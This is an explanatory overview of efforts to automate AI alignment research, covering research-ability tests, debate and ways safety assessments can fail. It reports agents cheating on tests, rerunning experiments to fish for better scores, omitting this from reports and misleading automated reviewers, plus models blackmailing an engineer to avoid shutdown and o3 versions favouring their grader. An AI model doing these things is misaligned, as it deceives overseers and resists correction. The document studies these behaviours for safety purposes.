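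The models are improving quickly, though. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about what to try next, which is often considered a human strength. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate AI wrote the code in every run, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

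Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. A model's score measured how efficiently it used the chip compared with the best human attempt on each task. If that expert needed 20 hours to reach a certain result and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The selection effect here favors the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn took the best of about three human attempts per task but averaged each model's results over six.

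The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models therefore reach a good result much more quickly, while the best result they can reach has improved more steadily. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, also found rapid improvement in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

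### Why the results point in different directions

Hong found that no model met the standard of an ordinary employee, while Jaffe and Sherburn found one that beat the best of several experts. The results probably differ mainly because of feedback. Each experiment in TasteVal returned a score within hours, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify. A model that misread one experiment would soon see its next idea fail and could try something else. GPT-6 Astra had no such feedback to show that its output limit was too low, so it had to notice for itself that a surprising result might be a mistake.

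The tasks also required different abilities. In TasteVal, the model received a question and a definition of success, and another AI did the programming. At Epoch, a model had to work out what the assignment called for, do all the work and decide what the reader needed to know. A serious weakness in any of these three tasks could make the result unusable.

The standards differ as well. TasteVal measures how quickly a model gets to a result. Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to use, and speed can't make up for a misleading chart. A model could be twice as efficient as an expert on TasteVal and still fail every one of Epoch's tasks.

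However, feedback is not enough when the problem needs a new idea. Epoch's InnovationEval tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Both models could measure their progress, but Sol achieved only 15% of the paper's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

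| Test | What the AI had to do | Standard of comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose and interpret experiments on a set question | Best of several experts | 2.3 times as efficient |
| InnovationEval | Invent a training technique and carry it out | A published technique | 15% of its gains |
| Epoch staff tasks | Complete a whole assignment | Work Epoch would accept from an employee | 82% average, no task passed |

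A published technique is a demanding standard, since most ideas that people try never become papers. InnovationEval has covered only one paper so far. Newer models have since appeared, but their training data probably includes that paper, so testing them can't show whether they would have invented the technique. They still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea remains difficult for a model even when the idea is in its training data.

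### How often do agents cheat or overclaim?

An agent cheats when it gets a score in a way the task forbids, and it overclaims when its report makes the work look more successful or original than it was. Both make a result less reliable, but overclaiming is harder to count because a report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

One way to measure cheating is to give a model a task that it cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, does this with coding tasks by changing a test so that it contradicts the instructions. For example, a model might be told to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while the test requires the program to treat 7 as not prime. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%.

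These models date from 2025. The figures for newer models are mostly lower, but they come from different situations and count different things.

| Study | Models | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Passing an impossible coding test | 76% and 54% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Confirmed cheating, per proposed method | 2.4% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5.0 and Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Cheating in the final submission | 0% |
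| Owen and Bye | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Inflated results in the write-up | Both models |

The 2.4% in the August experiment is 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score, which is a deliberate use of the selection effect described earlier. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

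A cheating rate of 2.4% per method can understate the problem. At that rate, a search through 150 methods would include about four cases of cheating. Because cheating is meant to raise the score, picking the highest-scoring method makes it more likely that one of those four is chosen. The rate is also a minimum, because it counts only cases that the monitor detected and a second AI confirmed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

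In TasteVal, an AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models. This is encouraging, but the result needs similar caution. People confirmed the cases the auditor flagged, so the count would leave out any cheating it missed. The count also covers only the submission that decided each run's result.

Fable 5 and Sol behaved worse in InnovationEval. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention them in its report. Both models also described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. In a later run, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial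 copy of the published technique and did not mention where the idea came from.

The results of these studies may differ partly because agents could make progress honestly in only some of them. In TasteVal and the August experiment, agents could make steady progress by following the rules. ImpossibleBench makes honest success impossible, and the models in InnovationEval were stuck. If this explanation is right, low rates of rule-breaking on manageable problems are a poor guide to how an agent will behave on a hard research question, where long periods without progress are normal. But the studies used different models and methods, so they can't show whether the explanation is right.

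It is often unclear whether an agent means to mislead. *why do models task game*, an investigation of such behaviour published on the AI Alignment Forum, found that models which misrepresented their work often showed no sign of planning to do so in their written reasoning. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." The investigation also found that, across many models, cheating on long tasks correlated with making up plausible answers to unanswerable questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Some models may therefore have a general tendency to produce whatever looks like success, though the evidence for this is weak.

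Other studies have found the same kinds of problems but did not measure intent. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well agents choose research questions, cites work in which agents reported results that did not match their own code. It also cites evidence that agents are overconfident about their success on coding tasks, even when the criteria are clear.

The person receiving the report needs much the same information whether the agent is dishonest or overconfident: how many runs it made, which ones it left out and what the code did. Owen and Bye had to check each of the models' results themselves, and they point out that this undercuts the value of using AI for the research.

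## Why can AI research mislead even without intent to deceive?

An AI that does its best and hides nothing can still convince people of something false. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a whole programme of automated alignment research could mislead people in this way, and that a company could release a dangerous model because the research seemed to show it was safe.

They picture AI development as a chain. The current generation of agents works with human researchers to align the next and to produce an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts the new agents to work, and they help assess the generation after that. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agents' research.

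Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that such a programme could produce research with serious errors nobody has noticed, leaving people confident and wrong. They set aside two other ways it could fail. The first agents could be scheming and sabotage the programme, or it could find no way to align the next model, in which case everyone would know there was a problem.

### How honest work leads to a false conclusion

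A useful safety assessment has to show that the risk is low and be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of models given a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming. To produce one, someone has to judge how well a good score on an indirect measure, such as an honesty test, predicts the model's behaviour in use, then combine many such judgements into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at both.

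AIs can learn the weaknesses in human judgement because developers train them partly on human judgements. Suppose reviewers routinely approve honesty tests that cover only general facts. An agent trained on their approval will keep designing such tests, and nobody will find out whether the tested model is honest about its own mistakes. The agent has no wish to mislead anyone, and the reviewers are unlikely to notice the gap because they overlook it too.

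In April 2026, Anthropic's agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered", which people had invented. If agents start inventing such scores themselves, an unnoticed flaw in one will affect every later study that tries to improve it.

### Five reasons why people may miss more of an AI's errors

People make mistakes in research too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why automation would make things worse. They give five reasons.

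Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, compared this to the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns poor moves that happen to beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A research agent trained against fallible reviewers could learn bad habits in the same way.

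AIs also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming and put the word "scheming" in the file's name, so the model being tested can tell what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer checking the statistics may never look at the file name.

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its faults, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's would be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones.

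The volume of AI research makes shared faults harder to find. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might rest on the same hidden assumption, while 1,000 papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair might not be enough, because three results can depend on each other when no two of them do. If people ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter, they have to trust its choice.

Some arguments may be impossible for people to understand, because they use concepts that people don't have or patterns found in more data than anyone could read. Irving described a milder case from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to make a long, complicated, false argument whose mistake neither debater could find.

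The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Researchers have measured shared errors directly, but the file name is a hypothetical example, and the arguments beyond human understanding would come from systems that don't exist yet.

### Why five passed tests can mean little

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that an assessment can be wrong even when no single study is. They imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong together.

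A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being misaligned before anyone tests it. It then passes five tests. A safe model always passes, while a misaligned one passes each test 20% of the time. The chance that the model is misaligned after all is

0.3 × L ÷ (0.3 × L + 0.7)

where L is the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If the tests are independent, L is 0.2 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.00032. The chance of misalignment falls to about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,300.

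Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every misaligned model pass. L is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.1003, and the chance of misalignment is about 4%, or 1 in 24. That is 300 times higher, although the model's test results are the same.

| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment if the tests are independent | Chance with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
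| 1 | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.014% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.000004% | 4.1% |

When tests may share a flaw, doubling them from five to ten barely reduces the risk. Adding a sixth test that doesn't share the flaw would cut the risk from about 4% to under 1%. To get it below 0.1% with the original five tests, researchers would have to be about 99.8% sure that there was no shared flaw.

The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right figure for real alignment tests. The figure can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that models lack a certain ability, and if the next model has it, their conclusions all fail at once. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated how often mortgage borrowers would default at the same time using data from years when house prices were mostly rising. Those estimates failed when prices fell across the country.

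Safety engineers have proposed using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These would help with known dependencies, such as two papers that use the same technique, but they can't include an assumption nobody has noticed.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, another co-author of the paper, have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence. Its founding announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, proposes alternating between theory and experiment, so that false progress must pass two different kinds of filter. This is the same idea as adding a sixth test of a different kind. The announcement adds that automated alignment research is possible in principle but may not work in time.

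### How science corrects its mistakes

Scientists have often been wrong for a long time, as they were about the aether, yet physics still made enormous progress. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this progress to researchers proposing many hypotheses, building on them, finding that some fail and revising them. This process works well in physics, where hypotheses are fairly easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are harder to confirm.

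Repeated trial also depends on people making different mistakes. Pfau, in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, argues that science is trustworthy because different groups work independently and criticise each other, so one group can catch what another has missed. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research in a field, the field would lose much of that variety. Pfau adds that an agent makes judgements throughout the work, down to which results to plot, so people couldn't simply check them separately.

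Another difficulty in alignment research is that the most informative experiment may be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares this to drug testing. The most direct test is to give the drug to a patient, but a harmful drug could kill them. A petri dish experiment is safe, but it may not show what the drug does in a person. Drug developers can move between the two in steps. With a superintelligent AI, the direct test would be to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

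Research on making AI more capable is easier to test. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can let it trade with imaginary funds, then with a small real account, and later let it help run a company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the one before, and a failure mostly costs money. The resulting AI may still be dangerous, but the developer can safely find out whether it is good at the task.

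Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do the hard-to-check parts of alignment research well the first time, which would require new ways of training them. Irving makes the weaker claim that researchers "don't necessarily get more than one shot". Irving counts experiments on current models as evidence, but superintelligent models may behave differently, and researchers would have to understand the difference in advance.

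### Human research has the same faults

Replacing people with AIs could make research less reliable only if human research is more reliable than AI research, and the human record is not impressive. In controlled trials cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and training them helped little. In a 2018 study of 204 randomly chosen papers from *Science*, researchers asked the authors for their data and code and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

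Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains systematic errors, but point to their five reasons why an AI's errors would be harder to find. Human reviewers' poor record doesn't help the case for automation much, because the same people would review the AI's work. It does make the comparison closer, because if people already miss most errors in human research, they have less room to do worse with an AI's.

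Bowkis and colleagues say that AI alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research, but nobody has measured whether it would. One way to find out would be to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them and count how many flaws they catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal for such a test, but its author now thinks that most of the plan doesn't work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI's help.

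### Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AIs can also review research, and some do it well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed up by the reviewer. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the problems the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

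In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similar rates for the strongest systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, although the weakest found almost nothing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and an AI reviewer could raise many. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked for them with an AI that looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, or 83%.

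These results seriously challenge the idea that AI errors will go unnoticed. But reviewers help most when they miss different things, and AI reviewers tend to miss the same ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers also shared 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't have, such as limited knowledge of the methods in a subfield.

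Litvak's figures also suggest that AI systems tend to miss the same errors. If the best system from each of the five developers had missed errors independently, the five together would have missed about two errors out of 100. In fact, all the systems together missed seven.

All seven were omissions, where Litvak had removed something the paper needed. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader should wonder whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. The agents that left repeated training runs out of their reports created the same kind of gap.

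Using models from different companies helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that errors are correlated across companies, and finds that they are also correlated across two different kinds of AI judge. Shared errors also make the problem harder to measure. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that common statistical methods assume models err independently, so these methods fail when models share errors.

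Giving reviewers better material may help more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of whether audits could detect hidden faults in the methods of AI-made research. The audits were right 54% of the time with only the finished manuscript, hardly better than guessing, and 82% of the time with the records of how the AI had done the work.

Researchers could also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. If they know that it contains errors they can't find, a million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones would. That would waste a lot of effort but create no false confidence. This is a good objection because Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on people being overconfident, and nobody has shown that they would be. But it is hard to know how much to discount the research. The right amount depends on how many errors people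 have missed, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to assume there are few.

### What can weaker models teach?

Developers can study today's models fairly safely and have learned a lot by doing so. Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple changes to training have been very effective. For instance, some Claude models took harmful actions on their own initiative in tests, but after Anthropic added training data aimed at this behavior, the rate fell to almost zero and stayed there. Leike expects the move from current models to an automated alignment researcher to be gradual, which would let safeguards develop along with the models.

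A reader replying to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly argues that AI progress has been fast but continuous, and that the gaps between releases are getting smaller. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, each safety assessment has to extrapolate only slightly beyond what people have already observed.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch because their intentions may appear in their written reasoning or their deception may be obvious. A method that works on such models might fail on one whose actions people can't follow. Leike similarly describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" and expects many current approaches to work differently once people can no longer understand what models do.

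Irving gives an example of good behaviour that didn't carry over to a new task. Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind developed around 2022, had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite when answering questions but would write racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may well generalise better, but thinks developers are relying on this too much.

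We don't know whether AI behaviour changes sharply when models pass human level. Results from one old chatbot can't settle this, and no current experiment can test it directly. Smooth progress in ability doesn't rule out a sharp change, because a small increase could take a model's work beyond what its reviewers can understand.

Leike also suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes and coding mistakes, but it would do little to catch a wrong assumption that all the replications share. Replication by people, or by a different method, would be more informative.

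### Are honest mistakes the greater danger?

There is a case for worrying more about an AI's honest mistakes than about deception, because honest mistakes are harder to see. An AI that cares more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding will often cut corners on easy tasks too, where people can catch it, which gives developers a warning and something to correct. An AI that tries hard but isn't good enough at alignment research gives no such warning. It may do well on everything people can check and then, on a harder problem, propose a wrong solution that looks right both to them and to itself.

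Deliberate deception and innocent error can be hard to separate in practice. Redwood Research suspects that when current models oversell their work, they are mostly following habits and something like motivated reasoning, without any consistent hidden goal. It expects the main cause to be training in which graders reward the wrong things on hard-to-check tasks, and thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if left unsolved. Even without a plan to deceive, such a model's errors aren't simply innocent, because they tend to make its work look better.

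One advantage of honest mistakes is that the AI isn't trying to protect them. If a reviewer asks, a well-meaning agent will look for holes in its own argument and hand over its records. A scheming agent might do neither. So honest mistakes are probably the greater danger when people have stopped looking for errors, and scheming when they are still looking hard. This fits Redwood Research's estimate that scheming makes up a larger share of the remaining risk for a careful developer than for a typical one.

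## Can AI be trained to do good work that people cannot grade?

Much of an AI model's training rewards it for getting high scores from a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Bowkis and colleagues warn that on tasks that are hard to check, this training can teach the model to make mistakes that the grader misses.

### How a model learns to please its grader

Even if the grader makes no mistakes during training, a model with perfect scores may be trying to do what its developers want, or it may be working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so training can't favour one over the other. They behave differently only when the grader is absent or wrong.

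*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The more each copy used the quotation marks that the grader preferred in its documents, the more reward-seeking the researchers judged the model to be.

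The documents had to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a helpful model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the model's instructions, since a capable model may recognise such an instruction as a test. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

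They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other authority, while their choices between the other authorities changed much less. Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, though it could finish its task only by using it. In the documents for this test, the grader rewarded either finishing the task or being honest, and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

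| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership described in its documents wanted the task finished. A new belief about the grader changed its behaviour. The documents didn't teach it to lie, because it had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of them.

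These figures come from intermediate versions without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that people used. The rise was clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward helps a model score well on almost any training task. Rewarding a model for cheating seems to strengthen reward-seeking too. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

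Safety training may not remove a model's tendency to seek reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the safety graders want will get full marks, so nothing in the training pushes it to change its motive. If people then give it research they can't grade, its good record on graded work is weak evidence that it will try to get the right answer.

### Training on tasks people can check

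One possible solution is to train a model only on tasks that people can grade well and rely on generalisation for the rest. Developers can't directly test whether good work carries over to tasks they can't grade, but they can test how far good behaviour carries over between situations they can grade.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with a known fault. Some of Anthropic's older models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

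| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data looks least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas fixed the model's behaviour on the test without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. A developer who had trained on those dilemmas and looked only at the test would have thought the model much safer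 than it was.

The quality of the answers mattered. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The gains from such documents also survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it good behaviour.

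This is evidence that alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But people could easily judge the answers because everyone involved agreed that the AI shouldn't blackmail anyone. The model never had to be right about something its teachers got wrong, as a researcher on a hard-to-check question might. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

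Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over and some didn't. They could tell which training carried over because they had tests with known right answers. For hard-to-check research, developers would have to predict this without being able to check the results.

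### A debate between two AIs

Scalable oversight instead helps people do the grading. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner.

Suppose a researcher has to judge whether a new training method makes a model more honest, but has no time to study it. One AI argues that it does, because the model's score on 500 honesty questions rose from 70% to 80%. A second AI objects that 200 of those questions are reworded versions of examples from the training data. The first AI replies that the wording is different. The second AI shows three of the pairs side by side and points out that the score on the other 300 questions barely moved. The judge can compare the pairs and recalculate the score in a few minutes, without understanding the training method or reading the model's answers.

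If developers reward the winner of a debate, each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and tricks. Debate can therefore work even with reward-seeking AIs that care only about winning, but true answers must be easier to defend to the particular judge than false ones. An AI might instead learn to exploit the judge's prior beliefs and biases, which researchers call judge hacking.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. This resembles how most people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with this consultant than with a debate. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent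 would have a reason to bring that evidence up.

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge. Judges stated their beliefs about the topic before seeing any arguments. Debate helped the human judges, especially the less confident ones. Weaker AI judges had mixed results, ranging from significant improvements to declines in accuracy, and in most settings they did not benefit as much as the humans. This is a problem for automated research because people have time to judge only a small fraction of the debates it would need.

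Other experiments on AI judges are more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a weaker judge rewards a stronger model's answers more accurately after seeing a critic's argument. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often at a given skill gap between overseer and AI. Success in all four games fell as the AI got stronger.

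Debate may not be the best format for every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. The weakest judges may have been unable to follow the debates. People who oversee superhuman AIs could be in the same position, so the effect may matter more than its size suggests. However, the result comes from one pair of models.

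Theorists have also looked for rules under which an honest debater can win. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work on when debate stays reliable against obfuscated arguments, like the long, false ones that won debates in Beth Barnes's experiments. These results hold only under stated conditions, and someone has to show that a real debate about alignment meets them. Carlsmith doubts that crowd workers paid for small online tasks could judge new research in string theory, however many AI debates they heard. But Carlsmith thinks judging alignment research at the level of the best human experts is much easier than judging superhuman work.

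### Why correlated evidence is hard to split up

Debate works by narrowing a large disagreement to a small question that the judge can answer. An overall safety assessment can be hard to narrow this way, because its conclusion depends on how the pieces of evidence fit together as well as on each piece.

Take the earlier example of a model with a 30% chance of being misaligned that passes five tests. A safe model always passes, and a misaligned one passes each test 20% of the time. Suppose the debaters argue about each test separately and the judge correctly concludes that the 20% figure is right for all five. The judge still doesn't know how many misaligned models would pass every test. Perhaps a different fifth of them passes each one, so none passes all five. Perhaps the same fifth passes them all, in which case the chance that this model is misaligned is

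0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%

Even after the judge has answered five small questions correctly, the chance of misalignment could be anywhere from zero to 7.9%. It would be 0.014% if the tests were independent, but what the judge has learned about each test separately doesn't show whether they are.

Debate can help if one of the AIs can name a flaw the tests share. It might argue that the same model wrote all five tests in a recognisable style, and the judge could compare the tests and decide. If neither AI can name a shared flaw, they can only argue about how likely it is that everyone has missed one. Answering that requires judging the whole body of evidence, and it doesn't break down into smaller questions that anyone can check.

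### Judging the work and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by trying to follow its arguments, or by checking whether its authors have a good reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most people can only do the second, and it often works well.

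People usually combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, how much a careful reader should trust an AI's research depends on whether the AI could have written something equally convincing but false, and whether it would try to.

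Researchers can study an AI's process through its behaviour. For example, they can train it on easy physics problems, test it on moderately hard ones that they can still mark, and use the result to estimate how well it will do on problems they can't mark. The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 also takes this approach, since it examines why a model behaves well.

They can also look at the model's written reasoning or its internal activity, but written reasoning is becoming less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring the model's internal activity.

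### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith proposes automating the research that people can judge by experiment or proof, then using that automated labour to develop better ways of judging the rest. In an August 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents fix ten known faults, which is a small example of the first stage.

In the next stage, agents would run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods. They might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. They might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether a debate helps those people notice. To test predictions about the future, they could train a model on data up to a certain date and ask it about later events. Methods that passed many such tests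 would then be used on conceptual alignment research, which has no known answers to check against.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances. Building an AI that can do physics doesn't require much new physics, and building one that can do conceptual research may not require much new conceptual research either. But Carlsmith accepts that someone must still combine the experimental evidence into a judgement about risk, which is partly conceptual work.

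A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that experiments depend on concepts from the start, because researchers need a clear idea of what they are trying to measure. The commenter thinks that researchers in some of the studies Carlsmith lists as good examples probably measured something else. If the commenter is right, an AI trained mainly on experimental feedback could do badly at the experimental stage too, and its mistakes would carry over into everything that followed.

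The objection is strongest for experiments that use a stand-in for something like honesty. It has less force against the string theory test, because the physicists either reach the hidden result or they don't. If they do, the oversight method worked on that problem, whatever its inventors believed about why. The weak point is the assumption that a method that worked in string theory will also work in alignment. More experiments can test that assumption in other fields, but not in alignment, where it matters most. As Carlsmith acknowledges, the behavioural evidence is also worth little if the AI is scheming, because the AI could be behaving well only while people are testing it.

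### Training good habits of belief revision

Josh Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes grading how an AI changes its mind. People would train agents on research questions and score how well they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. The agents would also have to report their findings as accurately as top human experts do. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who influence the stone's path without carrying it to the target.

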